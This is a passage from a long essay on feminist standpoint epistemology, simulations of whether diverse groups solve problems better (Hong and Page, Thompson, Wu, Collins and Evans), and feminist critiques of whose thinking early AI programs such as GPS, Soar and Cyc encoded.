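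More women entered the field just as studies grew longer, observers visited more sites, biologists developed new theories of sexual selection and the women's movement grew, so no one can cleanly separate these causes. Most likely, the women's position helped decide which questions researchers asked, while better sampling and longer studies explain why the answers held up. This account is close to Harding's claim that marginal lives supply problems and not solutions. It does not go as far as premise 4, because a man who used Altmann's method carefully should have obtained the same results.

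Wylie gives a case from archaeology in which the newcomers' presence seems to have mattered more. Archaeologists began to study gender seriously around the time the first cohorts with more than 20% women entered the field, and women did most of this work. They challenged sexist assumptions in nearly every active area of research. Yet nearly half the people at the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, said they had no connection with feminism. Wylie thinks simply being women in a very masculine discipline made some of them doubt its assumptions about men and women. If she is right, people can gain something from a social location before they have achieved any standpoint. Some of these archaeologists may also have been young researchers looking for a topic their seniors had not used up.

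### If every view is partial, why prefer one?

Standpoint theorists say that nobody has an impartial view and that some views are better than others. But it seems that to call one view better, somebody would have to compare them all impartially. Philosophers call this the bias paradox. The political theorist Susan Hekman complained in 1997 that these theorists never explain why research that starts from women's lives should be more objective.

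Wylie replies that people already have ordinary standards for judging claims. A good account fits the detailed evidence, applies to more than one case, agrees with what is already well established and explains what happened. People can apply these standards without being free of a standpoint. For example, a court can work out that a witness on the corner saw more of a road accident than a witness behind a bus, even though each saw it from a particular place. Harding points out that feminist claims often contradict older ones, such as the claim that women's uteruses wander about their bodies when they take mathematics courses. In such cases, one of the two claims must be false.

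The philosopher Kristina Rolin offers another reply, which Wylie (2006) summarises in *When Difference Makes a Difference*. She argues that people never justify all their beliefs at once, but take some for granted until somebody gives a reason to doubt them. A claim that one group is better placed to know something can be justified in the same way, without a final foundation. Her example is the study of women in science. In the 1970s a sociologist could take it for granted that only open discrimination or women's own choices could explain why so few women reached the top. Women who worked in laboratories helped to show that an accumulation of small slights and exclusions, like those on the MIT women's list, could also explain it.

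These replies resolve the paradox. But if ordinary evidence decides whether a group is better placed, then in any given case the group may turn out not to be, and some standpoint theorists may not have wanted to accept that.

### Which women?

Critics also object that a "women's standpoint" treats half of humanity as one group. The objection applies partly to Hartsock's early work and more strongly to Gilligan's account of women's moral reasoning. The women who wrote the MIT report made a similar mistake on a small scale when they did not notice that their list demeaned the secretaries.

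Harding replies that there is no typical woman's life. She says researchers should start from many lives, including those of women whose interests conflict, and that each will be a good starting point for explaining some part of society. She admits that this may look impossible, but answers that mothers, domestic workers and negotiators do it every day. Wylie says that standpoint theorists now all agree that a standpoint must not rest on a fixed female nature. On this reading, women share a position in a set of institutions, which can change.

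This answers the charge, but it also brings Harding closer to Longino. If poor women, rich women, migrants and secretaries each see part of the truth, a researcher needs all of their perspectives, and Harding's argument depends less and less on the claim that any one position is better.

### What oppression takes away, and Narayan's caution

Oppressed people often lack schooling, free time, books and contacts. The philosopher Susan Haack adds that people in power control much of the information that reaches those below them, which, if anything, suggests a disadvantage. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, whose work Wylie also summarises, describes a more basic loss, in which people may lack words for what is happening to them. Before the mid-1970s, American women had no common name for unwanted sexual advances at work, and many found it hard to explain to others, or even to themselves, what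 was wrong.

Fricker's example also shows how people can overcome the loss. In 1975 a group of women at Cornell took up the case of Carmita Wood, who had left her job in a physics department there because of a professor's advances. They compared their experiences and settled on the term "sexual harassment". This is a very clear case of achieving a standpoint. But these women had some education, time to meet and people who would listen, and many others had none of these.

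Uma Narayan, a feminist philosopher who grew up in India, discussed these disadvantages most carefully in a 1989 essay. She accepted that oppressed people know everyday life under oppression better than others do. But she thought they might well not know how it arose or what keeps it going, because they often lack the education to find out. Wylie gives the example of workers in the factories along Mexico's border with the United States. They know exactly how managers speed up the line, but they may have no way of knowing why the company moved there from West Virginia, or whether it will leave for Indonesia.

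Narayan also doubted that people who live in two worlds usually get the best of both. Jeong notes that Narayan alluded to colonial subjects who had to learn the colonisers' language and seldom mastered both languages. Some people keep the two worlds apart and behave in each as others expect. Others adopt one and try to forget the other. A person who criticises both may no longer feel at home anywhere. Narayan's doubts bear on premise 3 because each of these outcomes is an alternative to learning by comparing the two views.

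Narayan also warned about the theory's political effects outside the West. Western feminists wanted to honour women's experience as mothers and carers because their own societies had belittled it. In India, traditionalists already praised women as wives and mothers, and used the praise to keep them at home. A theory that finds special wisdom in housework could help them do so. She also thought that Western feminists could attack liberal ideas such as individual rights at less risk than women who were still trying to win those rights. On this account, standpoint theory had taken some of its assumptions from the position of women in American universities.

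Narayan still accepted the idea of epistemic advantage. She asked outsiders for "methodological humility". When an insider's claim about her oppression seems wrong to outsiders, they should at first assume that they may be missing something. They can still disagree in the end.

### The demand for evidence

Haack and another philosopher, Cassandra Pinnick, have asked standpoint theorists to prove their case. Haack finds the phrase "feminist epistemology" about as odd as "Republican epistemology", because whether evidence supports a claim doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Pinnick argues that if research from a feminist standpoint is better, someone should be able to show this by comparing it with other research, but that nobody has.

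Wylie replies that feminists have improved a science in many cases. They looked for evidence that others had ignored and thought of explanations that others had not considered. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson adds a practical example from village groups that manage forests in India and Nepal. Women gathered most of the forest products, but the groups had largely kept them out of decisions. Where villagers found ways to include them, the whole community could benefit from the women's knowledge.

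These cases partly answer Haack, because politics can decide where someone looks and what she finds there may still be good evidence. They do not meet Pinnick's demand, because the writers chose them after seeing that they had turned out well, and nobody has made a comparable list of feminist hypotheses that failed. The villagers' knowledge also came from using the forest, and men who gathered firewood every day would have known much the same things, whether or not they were oppressed. Wylie's most detailed example of an epistemic advantage is Blanche, a fictional character whom the novelist chose to make right.

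A fair test of premise 4 would not be very hard to design. Researchers could collect discrimination complaints where documents that emerged later showed what had happened. They could show the original evidence to equally trained people from different backgrounds, including some who had taken part in the kind of shared discussion that standpoint theorists recommend, and count how often they missed discrimination or saw it where there was none. Until someone does this for a range of subjects, premise 4 remains plausible for knowledge of how discrimination works from day to day, but is little more than a guess for more distant subjects such as memory or vision.

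### Can other people share the advantage?

The philosopher Lidal Dror grants that oppressed people often know more about their oppression than others do, because they see more of it and have stronger reasons to think about it. But he thinks nothing in principle keeps others from learning the same things. A man who reads, listens, asks questions and cares about the answers can come to know what a woman knows about discrimination at work, even if he never knows how it feels.

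IAI's *Science benefits from multiple standpoints* describes scientists' traditional requirement that evidence should in principle be open to anyone, even if some people need years of training to follow it. The philosopher Rebecca Kukla disputes this, arguing that experience can train perception itself, so some people may be entitled to judge on grounds that others cannot check for themselves. For example, a woman who has sat through hundreds of meetings may hear contempt in a remark that sounds harmless to a man. But a radiologist also sees things in an X-ray that a patient cannot, and radiologists can train other people and test how often they are right. Harry Collins and Robert Evans would judge people by this kind of expertise instead of by their social position.

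Dror's argument does little to weaken Harding's position, because she said herself that men can and should start from women's lives, and named John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass among those who did. Patricia Hill Collins was stricter than Harding; she welcomed help from other groups but thought they could not produce Black feminist thought without Black women. One practical reason is that a man who wants to learn from women's experience needs women who are free to tell him about it and to correct him when he gets it wrong. If the MIT women had not written their report, sympathetic professors like David Reed would have had much less to learn from. In principle anyone could have discovered what was in it, but the men had worked in the same laboratories for years and had not.

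*Being marginalized doesn't make you smarter* (2026), from Love of All Wisdom, the blog that quoted Lukács, accepts that Black women improved sociology in the 1980s, but argues that their insights were valuable simply because sociologists had left them out until then. Other kinds of neglected experience can be just as useful. For example, Raj Reddy's knowledge of Indian scripts, which did not come from being oppressed, helped him with speech recognition.

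This explanation covers many of the theory's best examples, including most of the facts that Collins said sociologists had omitted. It works less well for knowledge about exclusion itself, because the people a group keeps out are the ones who learn how it does so. One could test the two explanations on a subject that people from many backgrounds have studied for decades. If marginal people still did better there than equally trained colleagues, their position would have to be part of the reason. Otherwise, the field had needed a variety of backgrounds. Researchers have used computer simulations to study when such variety helps a group.

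## When a mixed group knows more than a uniform one

Jeong distinguishes two arguments for why outsiders may improve a science. One is that they know more about certain subjects than insiders do, and the other is that they make different mistakes and try different methods. Researchers have modeled the two separately.

Demographic diversity is variety in the gender, ethnicity, nationality, class or similar traits of a group's members. Cognitive diversity is variety in their knowledge, methods and assumptions. Nearly all models of why variety helps are about cognitive diversity, which a demographically diverse group may or may not have.

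### Errors that cancel

Several people estimate a quantity, such as how many weeks an experiment will take, and the group uses their average. Let s² be the variance of each person's error, a measure of how widely the estimates scatter around the truth. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 1 if they always make the same mistakes and 0 if their mistakes are unrelated. The error of an average of n estimates then has the variance

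s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the n errors and dividing by n². The squared sum has n terms that multiply an error by itself, which average s², and n(n − 1) terms that multiply one person's error by another's, which average rs².

When two people average their estimates and each person's error has variance s² = 1, the average has an error variance of 0.8 for a pair whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, and 0.6 for a pair with a correlation of 0.2. Everyone in both pairs is equally accurate alone, so the second pair does better only because its members' errors cancel more often.

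Adding more people of the same kind helps less and less, because the variance never falls below rs². A hundred people whose errors correlate at 0.6 have a variance of 0.604s², slightly worse than the 0.6s² of two people whose errors correlate at 0.2. If a newcomer's errors correlate at 0.2 with those of the person she joins, her typical error can be almost 30% larger than his, and the pair will still match two people who are both as accurate as he is but whose errors correlate at 0.6.

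Jeong calls the general idea the dispersion of biases. If historians from hostile countries agree about how a war began, their agreement is less likely to come from a shared prejudice. But the formula assumes that individual errors scatter around the truth. If everyone in the group is biased in the same direction, averaging does not remove the bias, and a new member helps only if she does not share it. Her sex alone does not determine whether she does. Two women who trained under the same professor may make similar mistakes, while a male chemist and a male sociologist may make different ones.

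Averaging also suits some tasks better than others. For example, it can't turn several wrong proofs into a correct one. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier findings that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more in hard technical or mathematical problems.

### Hong and Page's simulation

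A varied group may still do better on problems like that because it has more approaches to try. Jeong's example is the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who could explain what had puzzled European and American economists because he was able and willing to collect data on Argentina.

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page built the best-known model of this. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, compared a team of the best individual problem-solvers with a team picked at random. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, repeated the simulation with slightly different numbers, as follows:

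1. The computer arranges 2,000 points in a ring and gives each a random value from 1 to 100. The points stand for possible solutions, and a higher value means a better one.
2. Each problem-solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as (3, 10, 1). From its starting point, this one checks the point 3 steps ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries 10 steps, then 1, then 3 again, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher value.
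3. There are 1,320 such lists. The computer runs each one from all 2,000 starting points, and the average value it reaches is its score.
4. The nine lists with the highest scores form one team, and nine lists picked at random form the other.
5. The members of a team take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher point.

Over 1,000 runs the random teams averaged 94.82 and the teams of top scorers 92.53. The random team won 97.6% of the time.

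The top scorers lost because they were too alike. In one run, all nine contained both 4 and 12, and the whole team had only five different numbers. A random team of nine has, on average, about eleven of the twelve possible numbers. When one top scorer gets stuck, the others are usually stuck too, while a random team probably still has a step that leads to a higher value.

The result became influential. A brief to the United States Supreme Court cited it in support of diversity in the armed forces. Hong and Page had also published a theorem alongside the simulation, and Page wrote in 2007 that the claim that diversity trumps ability was "true, just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true".

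The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that the theorem is false as stated because it also needs to assume that no two solutions have the same value. She considers the corrected theorem trivial. She illustrates this with six problem-solvers who each sometimes get stuck, but never when all six work together. One team is picked by rolling a die fifty times and adding a copy of the problem-solver with that number each time. It will almost certainly include all six, so it will always find the best solution. The other team is the best fifty problem-solvers from 10,000 rolls. These will be fifty copies of the single best one, and they all get stuck in the same places. Thompson remarks that ten copies of a program would likewise paint the same wall of a house ten times, whereas ten people would divide up the walls. The theorem therefore compares a team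 that includes every problem-solver with a team of identical copies, which is not a choice any employer faces.

Thompson's criticism of the theorem does not apply to the simulation, which she reproduced. But she attributed the random team's success to randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than to diversity. When she built teams to be as diverse as possible, they did worse than a typical random team. Grim and colleagues, however, found that their most diverse teams beat random ones at every setting they charted.

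They probably disagree because they measured variety differently. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, which counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different because no number is in the same position, although both contain the same three steps. Grim and colleagues avoided repeating numbers within a team. Variety seems to have helped when it gave a team more steps to try, and Thompson's result is mainly a reason to distrust Hong and Page's measure.

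### When the best performers win

Grim and colleagues objected to the phrase "diversity trumps ability" on the grounds that the top scorers had no real ability. Each top scorer's list of three numbers happened to suit one random ring. Real ability should carry over to other rings, but a list's score on one ring had a correlation of only 0.16 with its score on another.

They therefore made smoother landscapes, where good solutions tend to lie near other good ones, by setting random values at points some distance apart and filling in rough slopes between them. When those points were two steps apart on average, the correlation between a list's scores on different landscapes rose to 0.96, so the top scorers had something more like expertise.

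On landscapes with an average gap of more than about four steps, the teams of top scorers won, but only by a small margin, such as 0.760 to 0.756 at a gap of six. The winner also depended on how many methods were available. At a gap of eight, the top scorers won when the lists used numbers up to 12, but the random teams won again when the numbers went up to 24 or more. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* similarly reports that random teams are more varied than expert ones when the landscape is rugged and many methods are available.

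How the team worked together also mattered. In another version, all nine members searched at once from the best point anyone had found so far. Mixed teams of top scorers and random members then beat both kinds of uniform team on every landscape, and those with three or four top scorers did best.

To apply this, an employer would have to know how smooth the problem is and how many ways there are to attack it, and nobody knows how to measure either for, say, research on memory. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeats Hong and Page's work and reaches an even more sceptical conclusion, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but these models give no reliable evidence of when.

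The problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model also have no sex, class or nationality. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns against treating evidence about one kind of diversity as evidence about another. Someone who cites Hong and Page as a reason to hire more women in a field needs separate evidence that women and men in that field tend to try different approaches.

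### How people could learn more because others ignore them

Hong and Page's model has no bearing on the other claim, that some disadvantaged people have an epistemic advantage. In *Epistemic advantage on the margin* (2022), the philosopher Jingyi Wu found that such an advantage could arise even if disadvantaged people had no special insight.

Imagine doctors who can prescribe an old drug that works half the time or a new one that works slightly more often. They know the new drug is either slightly better or slightly worse, but not which. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. Those who are more than 50% confident prescribe it, and the rest prescribe the old one. They share their results, and everyone revises their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

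Suppose the new drug works either 60% or 40% of the time, and a doctor is 70% confident that the figure is 60%. After one success, her confidence becomes

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 78%.

After one failure it would drop to 61%. She learns nothing about the new drug by prescribing the old one. So if a run of bad luck brings everyone down to 50% or below, nobody will prescribe the new drug again, and they will never find out that it was better.

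Wu then divided the doctors into two groups. Those in the dominant group use only one another's results, while those in the marginalised group use everybody's. Wu simulated communities of 3 to 18 doctors, with 10,000 runs for each combination of settings.

The marginalised group reached the truth more often than the dominant group, and faster, which is not very surprising since it had more data. Except on very easy problems, it also reached the truth more often than a community in which everybody counted everybody's results, even though each doctor there had just as much data. When all the doctors hear about the same early failures, they may all give up on the new drug together. Wu's dominant doctors hear fewer reports, so some of them keep prescribing it for longer. The marginalised doctors see those later results and can change their minds.

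The community as a whole reached the truth less often and more slowly than one in which everyone listened, because the dominant doctors learned only as well as a small, isolated group would. Wu stresses that nobody should ignore colleagues to produce this effect, which depends on an injustice and harms most of the people involved.

The variations in Wu's dissertation *Those Who Know Better* (2023) help to separate the causes. When members of both groups had the same number of sources on average, the marginalised group still found the truth more often but usually took longer. When the dominant group discounted the marginalised group's results without ignoring them, both groups always ended up with the same belief, so the marginalised group's only advantage was speed.

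The advantage depends on marginalised people seeing the dominant group's evidence. Kevin Zollman, who introduced this type of model to the philosophy of science, points out in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that the model does not apply to people who are shut out of education. It fits the women at MIT only partly, because some of them stopped joining the informal talk and so heard less. Soviet AI researchers may fit better, since they studied Newell and Simon's programs closely, while leading American laboratories paid much less attention to Soviet programs. But the Soviet researchers had worse computers, and Wu's model assumes that both groups have equal means.

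A dominant group gets the advantage instead if it keeps its own results secret and uses everyone else's. Wu gives the example of industrial scientists who read academic research but do not publish their own. In this model, people gain by receiving evidence from others who do not receive theirs, so a drug company can benefit in the same way as an oppressed minority. Wu acknowledges that this is not what Hartsock had in mind when she argued from women's work.

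A group can keep several approaches in use without ignoring anyone. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* treats this temporary variety as useful in many models. Wu found that a simple way to maintain it is for members to copy a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own, and simulated groups that did this performed better in the long run than those whose members always copied the best solution. A laboratory might therefore get some of the benefits of variety without changing its membership, by changing how its members share ideas.

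### Can scientists learn it by talking?

In *Virtual diversity* (2024), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, with Luis Reyes-Galindo, also distinguish variety of knowledge from variety of people. They support demographic diversity as a matter of justice but argue that it seldom supplies the knowledge a science lacks.

Part of their argument is that even if science recruited from every background in exact proportion, a team would rarely include someone with the relevant experience. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, British government scientists advised sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, on how to handle animals grazing on contaminated hills, but ignored what the farmers knew about sheep. If one person in 10,000 grew up on such a farm, a proportionally recruited team of twenty scientists would include such a person about 0.2% of the time. For the same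 reason, a patient with a rare disease will almost never find a doctor who has had it.

Collins and colleagues therefore want scientists to learn from the people who have the experience. Someone who spends long enough talking with sheep farmers can come to understand their work and make sound judgments about it without being able to run a farm. Collins and colleagues call this interactional expertise, and they call a scientific community that gains outsiders' knowledge this way virtually diverse. Researchers can test for interactional expertise by having the learner try to pass as a member of the group in conversation.

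Collins and colleagues set three conditions: the group must have a rich language for the subject, it must let the learner join in its social life, and the learner must have the means to stay for a long time. In Siribinha, a fishing village in north-eastern Brazil, researchers who learned this way found that the official fishing restrictions did not match the local spawning season. Changing the dates helped both the fishers and the fish. Collins and colleagues also warn against scientists having a few superficial conversations and then feeling entitled to speak for the group.

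They accept that hiring can fill a gap when nearly everyone in the excluded group has the missing experience. Their examples are women in primatology and in the study of reproduction, where biologists had described the egg as passively waiting for an active sperm. They consider these cases unusual.

Experience also has limits as evidence. When the doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested in 1998 that a common childhood vaccine caused autism, some parents believed him because they had seen the signs appear soon after the injection. They were right about the timing but could not tell the cause from it. Measles returned as vaccination fell. Collins and colleagues think scientists who welcome outsiders' views need a way to decide which views are relevant to the question.

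Collins and colleagues' argument is weaker where they try to separate injustice from damage to science. James Watson and Francis Crick used Rosalind Franklin's X-ray work in discovering the structure of DNA and, by the usual account, did not give her proper credit. Collins and colleagues say this wronged Franklin but did not harm the science, because Watson and Crick used her results. A referee objected that with more recognition she might have started other lines of research, and they replied that nobody can know. That is true, but it means they count only damage to research that somebody completed, which excludes Eleanor Gibson's unfinished goat experiment.

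### The standpoint reply

Standpoint theorists can accept much of this, and Collins and colleagues quote Harding to support their view. In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, Toole (2023) distinguishes the advantage of a social location from the advantage of an achieved standpoint. If a standpoint takes work, other people may be able to do some of that work. In *That's Above My Paygrade*, Tilton (2024) even treats the idea that privileged people cannot understand oppression as an excuse for staying ignorant.

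But somebody has to start the conversation. The scientists in Cumbria never tried to learn the farmers' language because they did not think the farmers had anything to teach them. As Longino argued, people seldom notice an assumption they all share. The farmers distrusted government scientists after earlier dealings with the nuclear industry, so they might not have welcomed a visitor. And when a scientist reports what outsiders know, the outsiders are usually not present to correct the report.

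Stinson and Vlaad (2024), in *A feeling for the algorithm*, discuss a 2017 video of an automatic soap dispenser that gives soap to a white man but not to a Black man until he holds a white paper towel under it. As some viewers replied, any competent engineer could have tested it on different skin tones, but engineers often try out their work on themselves. The three most cited papers on face recognition all include pictures of their authors. A team with a dark-skinned engineer would probably have found the fault the first time that engineer tried the dispenser.

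Stinson and Vlaad still think this is a weak argument for diversity if diversity just means hiring a representative of each group. A small company cannot employ someone from every group, no individual can speak for all women or all Black people, and a lone recruit without allies or authority changes little. They prefer teams and networks of people with different kinds of expertise who can talk to one another and may work out together what none of them knew alone. This is close to virtual diversity, except that the outsiders take part in the work. Long conversations should work well once scientists know what they are missing, but they are more likely to need colleagues who run into the problem themselves to find the gaps they have not noticed.

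### From simulations to real laboratories

A simulation can prove that something is possible. Wu showed that people can learn more because others ignore them, which few would have guessed. A simulation can also reveal conditions that are easy to miss in a verbal argument, as it did when Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscape.

Hong and Page's model cannot show that a particular laboratory meets its conditions. In the model, problem-solvers always pass on their best solution, and the next one always builds on it. A laboratory where men ignore women's technical questions, as some did at MIT, could hire people with new methods and never use those methods. It is also unclear how diversity affects the way people talk to one another. Jeong cites the idea that people in uniform groups become complacent and criticise one another less, but also experiments in which ethnically mixed groups were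 worse at sharing and using information.

Researchers could estimate r directly by asking the members of a laboratory to predict the results of experiments before running them, and then comparing everyone's errors. If a man's errors correlated less with a woman's than with another man's, and both sexes were about equally accurate, the average of a mixed pair's predictions would be more accurate than the average of two men's. This method would require no assumptions about landscapes or heuristics, and researchers have already compared the errors of AI engineers in much the same way.

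## Whose thinking and beliefs early AI programs contained

Newell and Simon wanted their programs to describe real people, unlike the problem-solvers in Hong and Page's simulation, which are just lists of three numbers. They recorded what a few students said while solving puzzles and tried to write programs that would solve the puzzles in the same way. From 1984, engineers on a project called Cyc typed common-sense facts into a computer one by one, relying largely on their own idea of what everyone knows.

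Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing* (1998) criticised both kinds of program from a feminist point of view. Adam taught computing in Manchester and had worked as a systems analyst. She argued that the knowledge in the programs came from small groups of educated people, mostly men, whom the builders had treated as representative of everyone. She was largely right about where the knowledge came from, but it is harder to say whether this made the programs wrong.

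### From a student's words to a program

A think-aloud protocol is a record of what a person says while solving a problem. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) treated thinking aloud as behaviour, like circling an answer on a test, and left the researcher to infer the steps of thought behind it. They did not ask people for theories about their own minds, which psychologists had good reasons to distrust.

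Suppose a student has to rewrite "R and (if not P, then Q)" as "(Q or P) and R", using a short list of rules. If R means that the kettle is on, P that there is tea and Q that there is coffee, both expressions mean that the kettle is on and there is tea or coffee. The student doesn't need to know this, because he only has to move the symbols. He might say, "The R is on the wrong side, so I'll swap them."

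In *The Problems with Problem Solving*, the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson (2012) describes how Newell and Simon developed a program from such remarks, a method he had trained in at Carnegie Mellon.

1. The researcher works out how the student sees the problem, including his goal and the moves he considers. Newell and Simon called the resulting set of possible situations and moves a problem space.
2. She translates each remark into a move in that space. Here the move is swapping the two halves.
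3. She looks at every point where he made that move, finds what those points had in common, and writes a rule, such as "if a part is on the wrong side, swap the halves".
4. She turns all the rules into a program, runs it, and compares its steps with the student's.

In logic problems Newell and Simon often found one pattern, means-ends analysis. The solver finds a difference between what he has and what he wants, and then makes a move that reduces that kind of difference. Their General Problem Solver (GPS) worked this way. It could solve the student's problem in three moves, the last of which appears in a worked example in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*:

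- R is on the left and should be on the right. A rule lets the program swap the two sides of an "and", which gives "(if not P, then Q) and R".
- The right-hand sides now match, but the left-hand side has an "if" where the goal has an "or". Another rule turns "if not P, then Q" into "P or Q", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
- Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. Swapping them gives "(Q or P) and R", which matches the goal, so the program stops.

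GPS used a table to look up which rule suited which difference, and Ohlsson points out that somebody had to write a new table for each type of task. So even a program called "general" depended on what its builders knew about the problem.

Protocols also took a lot of work to analyse. Ohlsson estimated that a single recording could take 10 to 30 hours, and Newell and Simon needed 95 pages to explain one person's 20 minutes with one puzzle. This helps to explain why there were so few subjects, but not why they were so alike. Waterman and Newell (1971) tried to automate part of the analysis in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*.

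### The people behind the theory

In *Human problem solving*, Newell and Simon (1972) wanted to advance "our understanding of how humans think", but according to Adam, they had studied only a few young men with a technical education at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, later part of Carnegie Mellon. She guesses that the men were "probably middle-class, probably white". Keyes and Creel (2022) summarise her account in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*. They call the subjects undergraduates but also mention that one of them had not been to college.

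The theory also rested on studies of people outside Pittsburgh. Frederic Bartlett had given people in England one of the same puzzles, and the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had studied how chess players choose a move. These groups were hardly representative of humanity either.

After GPS, Newell worked increasingly on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept such programs from becoming fully general, according to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024). His most ambitious attempt was Soar, developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s. The University at Buffalo course page *GPS* (2002) lists Soar as a descendant of GPS. The name originally stood for "State, Operator and Result". A state is a situation such as "(P or Q) and R", an operator is a move such as swapping, and the result is the new situation. Soar handles every task as a search from state to state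 until it reaches a goal, which is how Newell and Simon had described their subjects' thinking.

Soar's connection to the students is looser than Keyes and Creel suggest when they write as if the students had been Soar's own test subjects. Programmers give Soar new rules for each kind of task, so it need not contain any particular student's way of doing logic. The assumption that solving a problem means searching a problem space is what carried over from the earlier work.

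Adam also objected that the students worked in a laboratory where they could not ask anyone for help. Soar's designers likewise wanted a system that could manage by itself. Outside the laboratory, a person who is stuck often asks a colleague. Soviet critics of thinking machines had similarly argued that human thinking is social, but they concluded that machines could not think at all.

### Does a narrow sample make the theory wrong?

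Having too few subjects is a different problem from having subjects who are too similar. If 30% of humanity solved a certain puzzle by an unusual method, a random sample of ten people from around the world would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. A sample of students from a group in which nobody used the method would never include one, even if it had 10,000 students instead of ten. Psychology's other narrow samples have the same limitation.

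Newell and Simon could reply that they did not average people together. Newell and colleagues wrote that a program used as a theory "describes one organism in a particular class of situations" and has to change when the organism does. One student is enough to show that a person can solve a logic problem by means-ends analysis. They expected one person's program to resemble another's only among people "possessing similar training and abilities". The title of their 1958 article refers to a theory of "human" problem solving, but they generalised more cautiously than it suggests.

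Because the method follows one person at a time, it can also reveal differences that an average would hide. Later researchers did apply it to women. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, reviews the theory using a protocol from a subject called Cathy. One woman's protocol can't show whether the sexes differ, but comparing protocols from many women and men could.

Newell and Simon could also reply that they made very few claims about all people. In *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article that shares its title with their book, they held that "a few, and only a few, gross characteristics" are the same for all tasks and all people. People take one step at a time, can hold only about seven symbols in short-term memory, and need five or ten seconds to store a new one in long-term memory. Most of the rest depends on the task.

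Their example is an arithmetic puzzle, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, and someone who tried five a minute would need about a month. Many people solve it in ten minutes or less, and they find the digits in roughly the same order. The puzzle itself largely determines that order. Since 5 + 5 is 10, T must be 0, with 1 to carry. In another column, O plus E gives O again, so E must be 0 or 9, and since T is 0, E is 9. A market trader in Lagos who had learned to add in columns would probably follow the same path as a student in Pittsburgh, more because of the sum than because of any similarity in how they think.

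However, the claim about memory and single steps is still about all people, and Simon and Newell drew some of their evidence for it from other psychologists' memory experiments, whose subjects were probably students as well. The claim may be true of everyone, but Simon and Newell had not shown that it was.

The part of the theory that did fail seems to have failed instead because people solve problems in different ways. Newell and Simon had at first hoped that means-ends analysis would explain problem solving in general, but by 1971 they had data from more tasks and called it a special case. In 1974 the psychologist James Greeno studied a puzzle about getting hobbits and orcs across a river in a small boat, and found that people worked forward in short runs of moves, which GPS did not explain well. Ohlsson gave people a puzzle about the order of six coloured blocks in a tower. Some pictured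 the whole tower and read off the answer, while others ruled out one colour after another. He concluded that strategies vary so much between tasks and people that nobody is likely to find a general one. The psychologist John Anderson (1993) still considered means-ends analysis the main way people organise problem solving, but he too thought the research had suffered from its inability to deal with variability.

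These researchers found the weakness without leaving the West, by giving people different puzzles or looking more closely at how individuals solved the same one. Newell and Simon may therefore have been misled more by their narrow choice of tasks than by their narrow choice of people, although problems with the choice of people would also have been harder to discover from Pittsburgh.

Simon and Newell acknowledged that they had tested the theory in detail on only three tasks (chess, logic and letter arithmetic), all highly structured. They also admitted that they could not yet explain how a person comes to see a new task as a particular problem space. Pushkin and Dmitry Pospelov were criticizing the same gap when they complained about the maze that somebody else has built.

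Studying other populations could have helped here. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria told unschooled peasants in Uzbekistan that all bears in the far north are white, and asked what colour the bears were in a certain northern town. Many would not answer, saying that they had never been there and that he should ask someone who had. They refused the puzzle rather than failing to solve it, and Newell and Simon's theory of search through a problem space covers only what happens after a person accepts a puzzle. Ohlsson still considers such search the best account of how people solve unfamiliar problems, but a seriously incomplete one.

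### Cyc and the speeding ticket

In the 1970s and 1980s many AI researchers turned from general problem-solvers to expert systems, which apply rules taken from a specialist in a field such as medicine or law. These systems were "brittle", meaning they failed badly on problems just outside their subject. A medical program might ask a man if he was pregnant. Douglas Lenat thought the solution was to give computers the common sense that specialists take for granted, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project in Austin, Texas, with large grants from American industry.

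Adam and Furnival (2010) explain in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity*, first published in 1995, that Cyc was supposed to contain what a person needs to know to understand a one-volume encyclopaedia. Its engineers wrote each fact in a formal language so that a program could combine it with others. For example, if Cyc contains the facts that Ann is in Manchester and that people's feet go where they go, it can derive that Ann's left foot is in Manchester. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha hoped that by 1999 nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc. Keyes and Creel say it was ready for commercial use in 2016.

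In 1990 Lenat and Guha wrote that everybody shares the knowledge in their program, including professors, waitresses, small children and even lawyers. They were partly joking, but they did intend to collect a single "consensus reality".

Cyc's engineers needed a way to record opinions they did not share, so they marked these as beliefs and attached them to the people who held them. An assertion without such a mark counted as knowledge and belonged to what they called "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". Lenat and Guha warned that "cobelieving communities make it easy to propagate rumors, prejudice, and superstition", but they do not seem to have considered that the builders of Cyc might be such a community.

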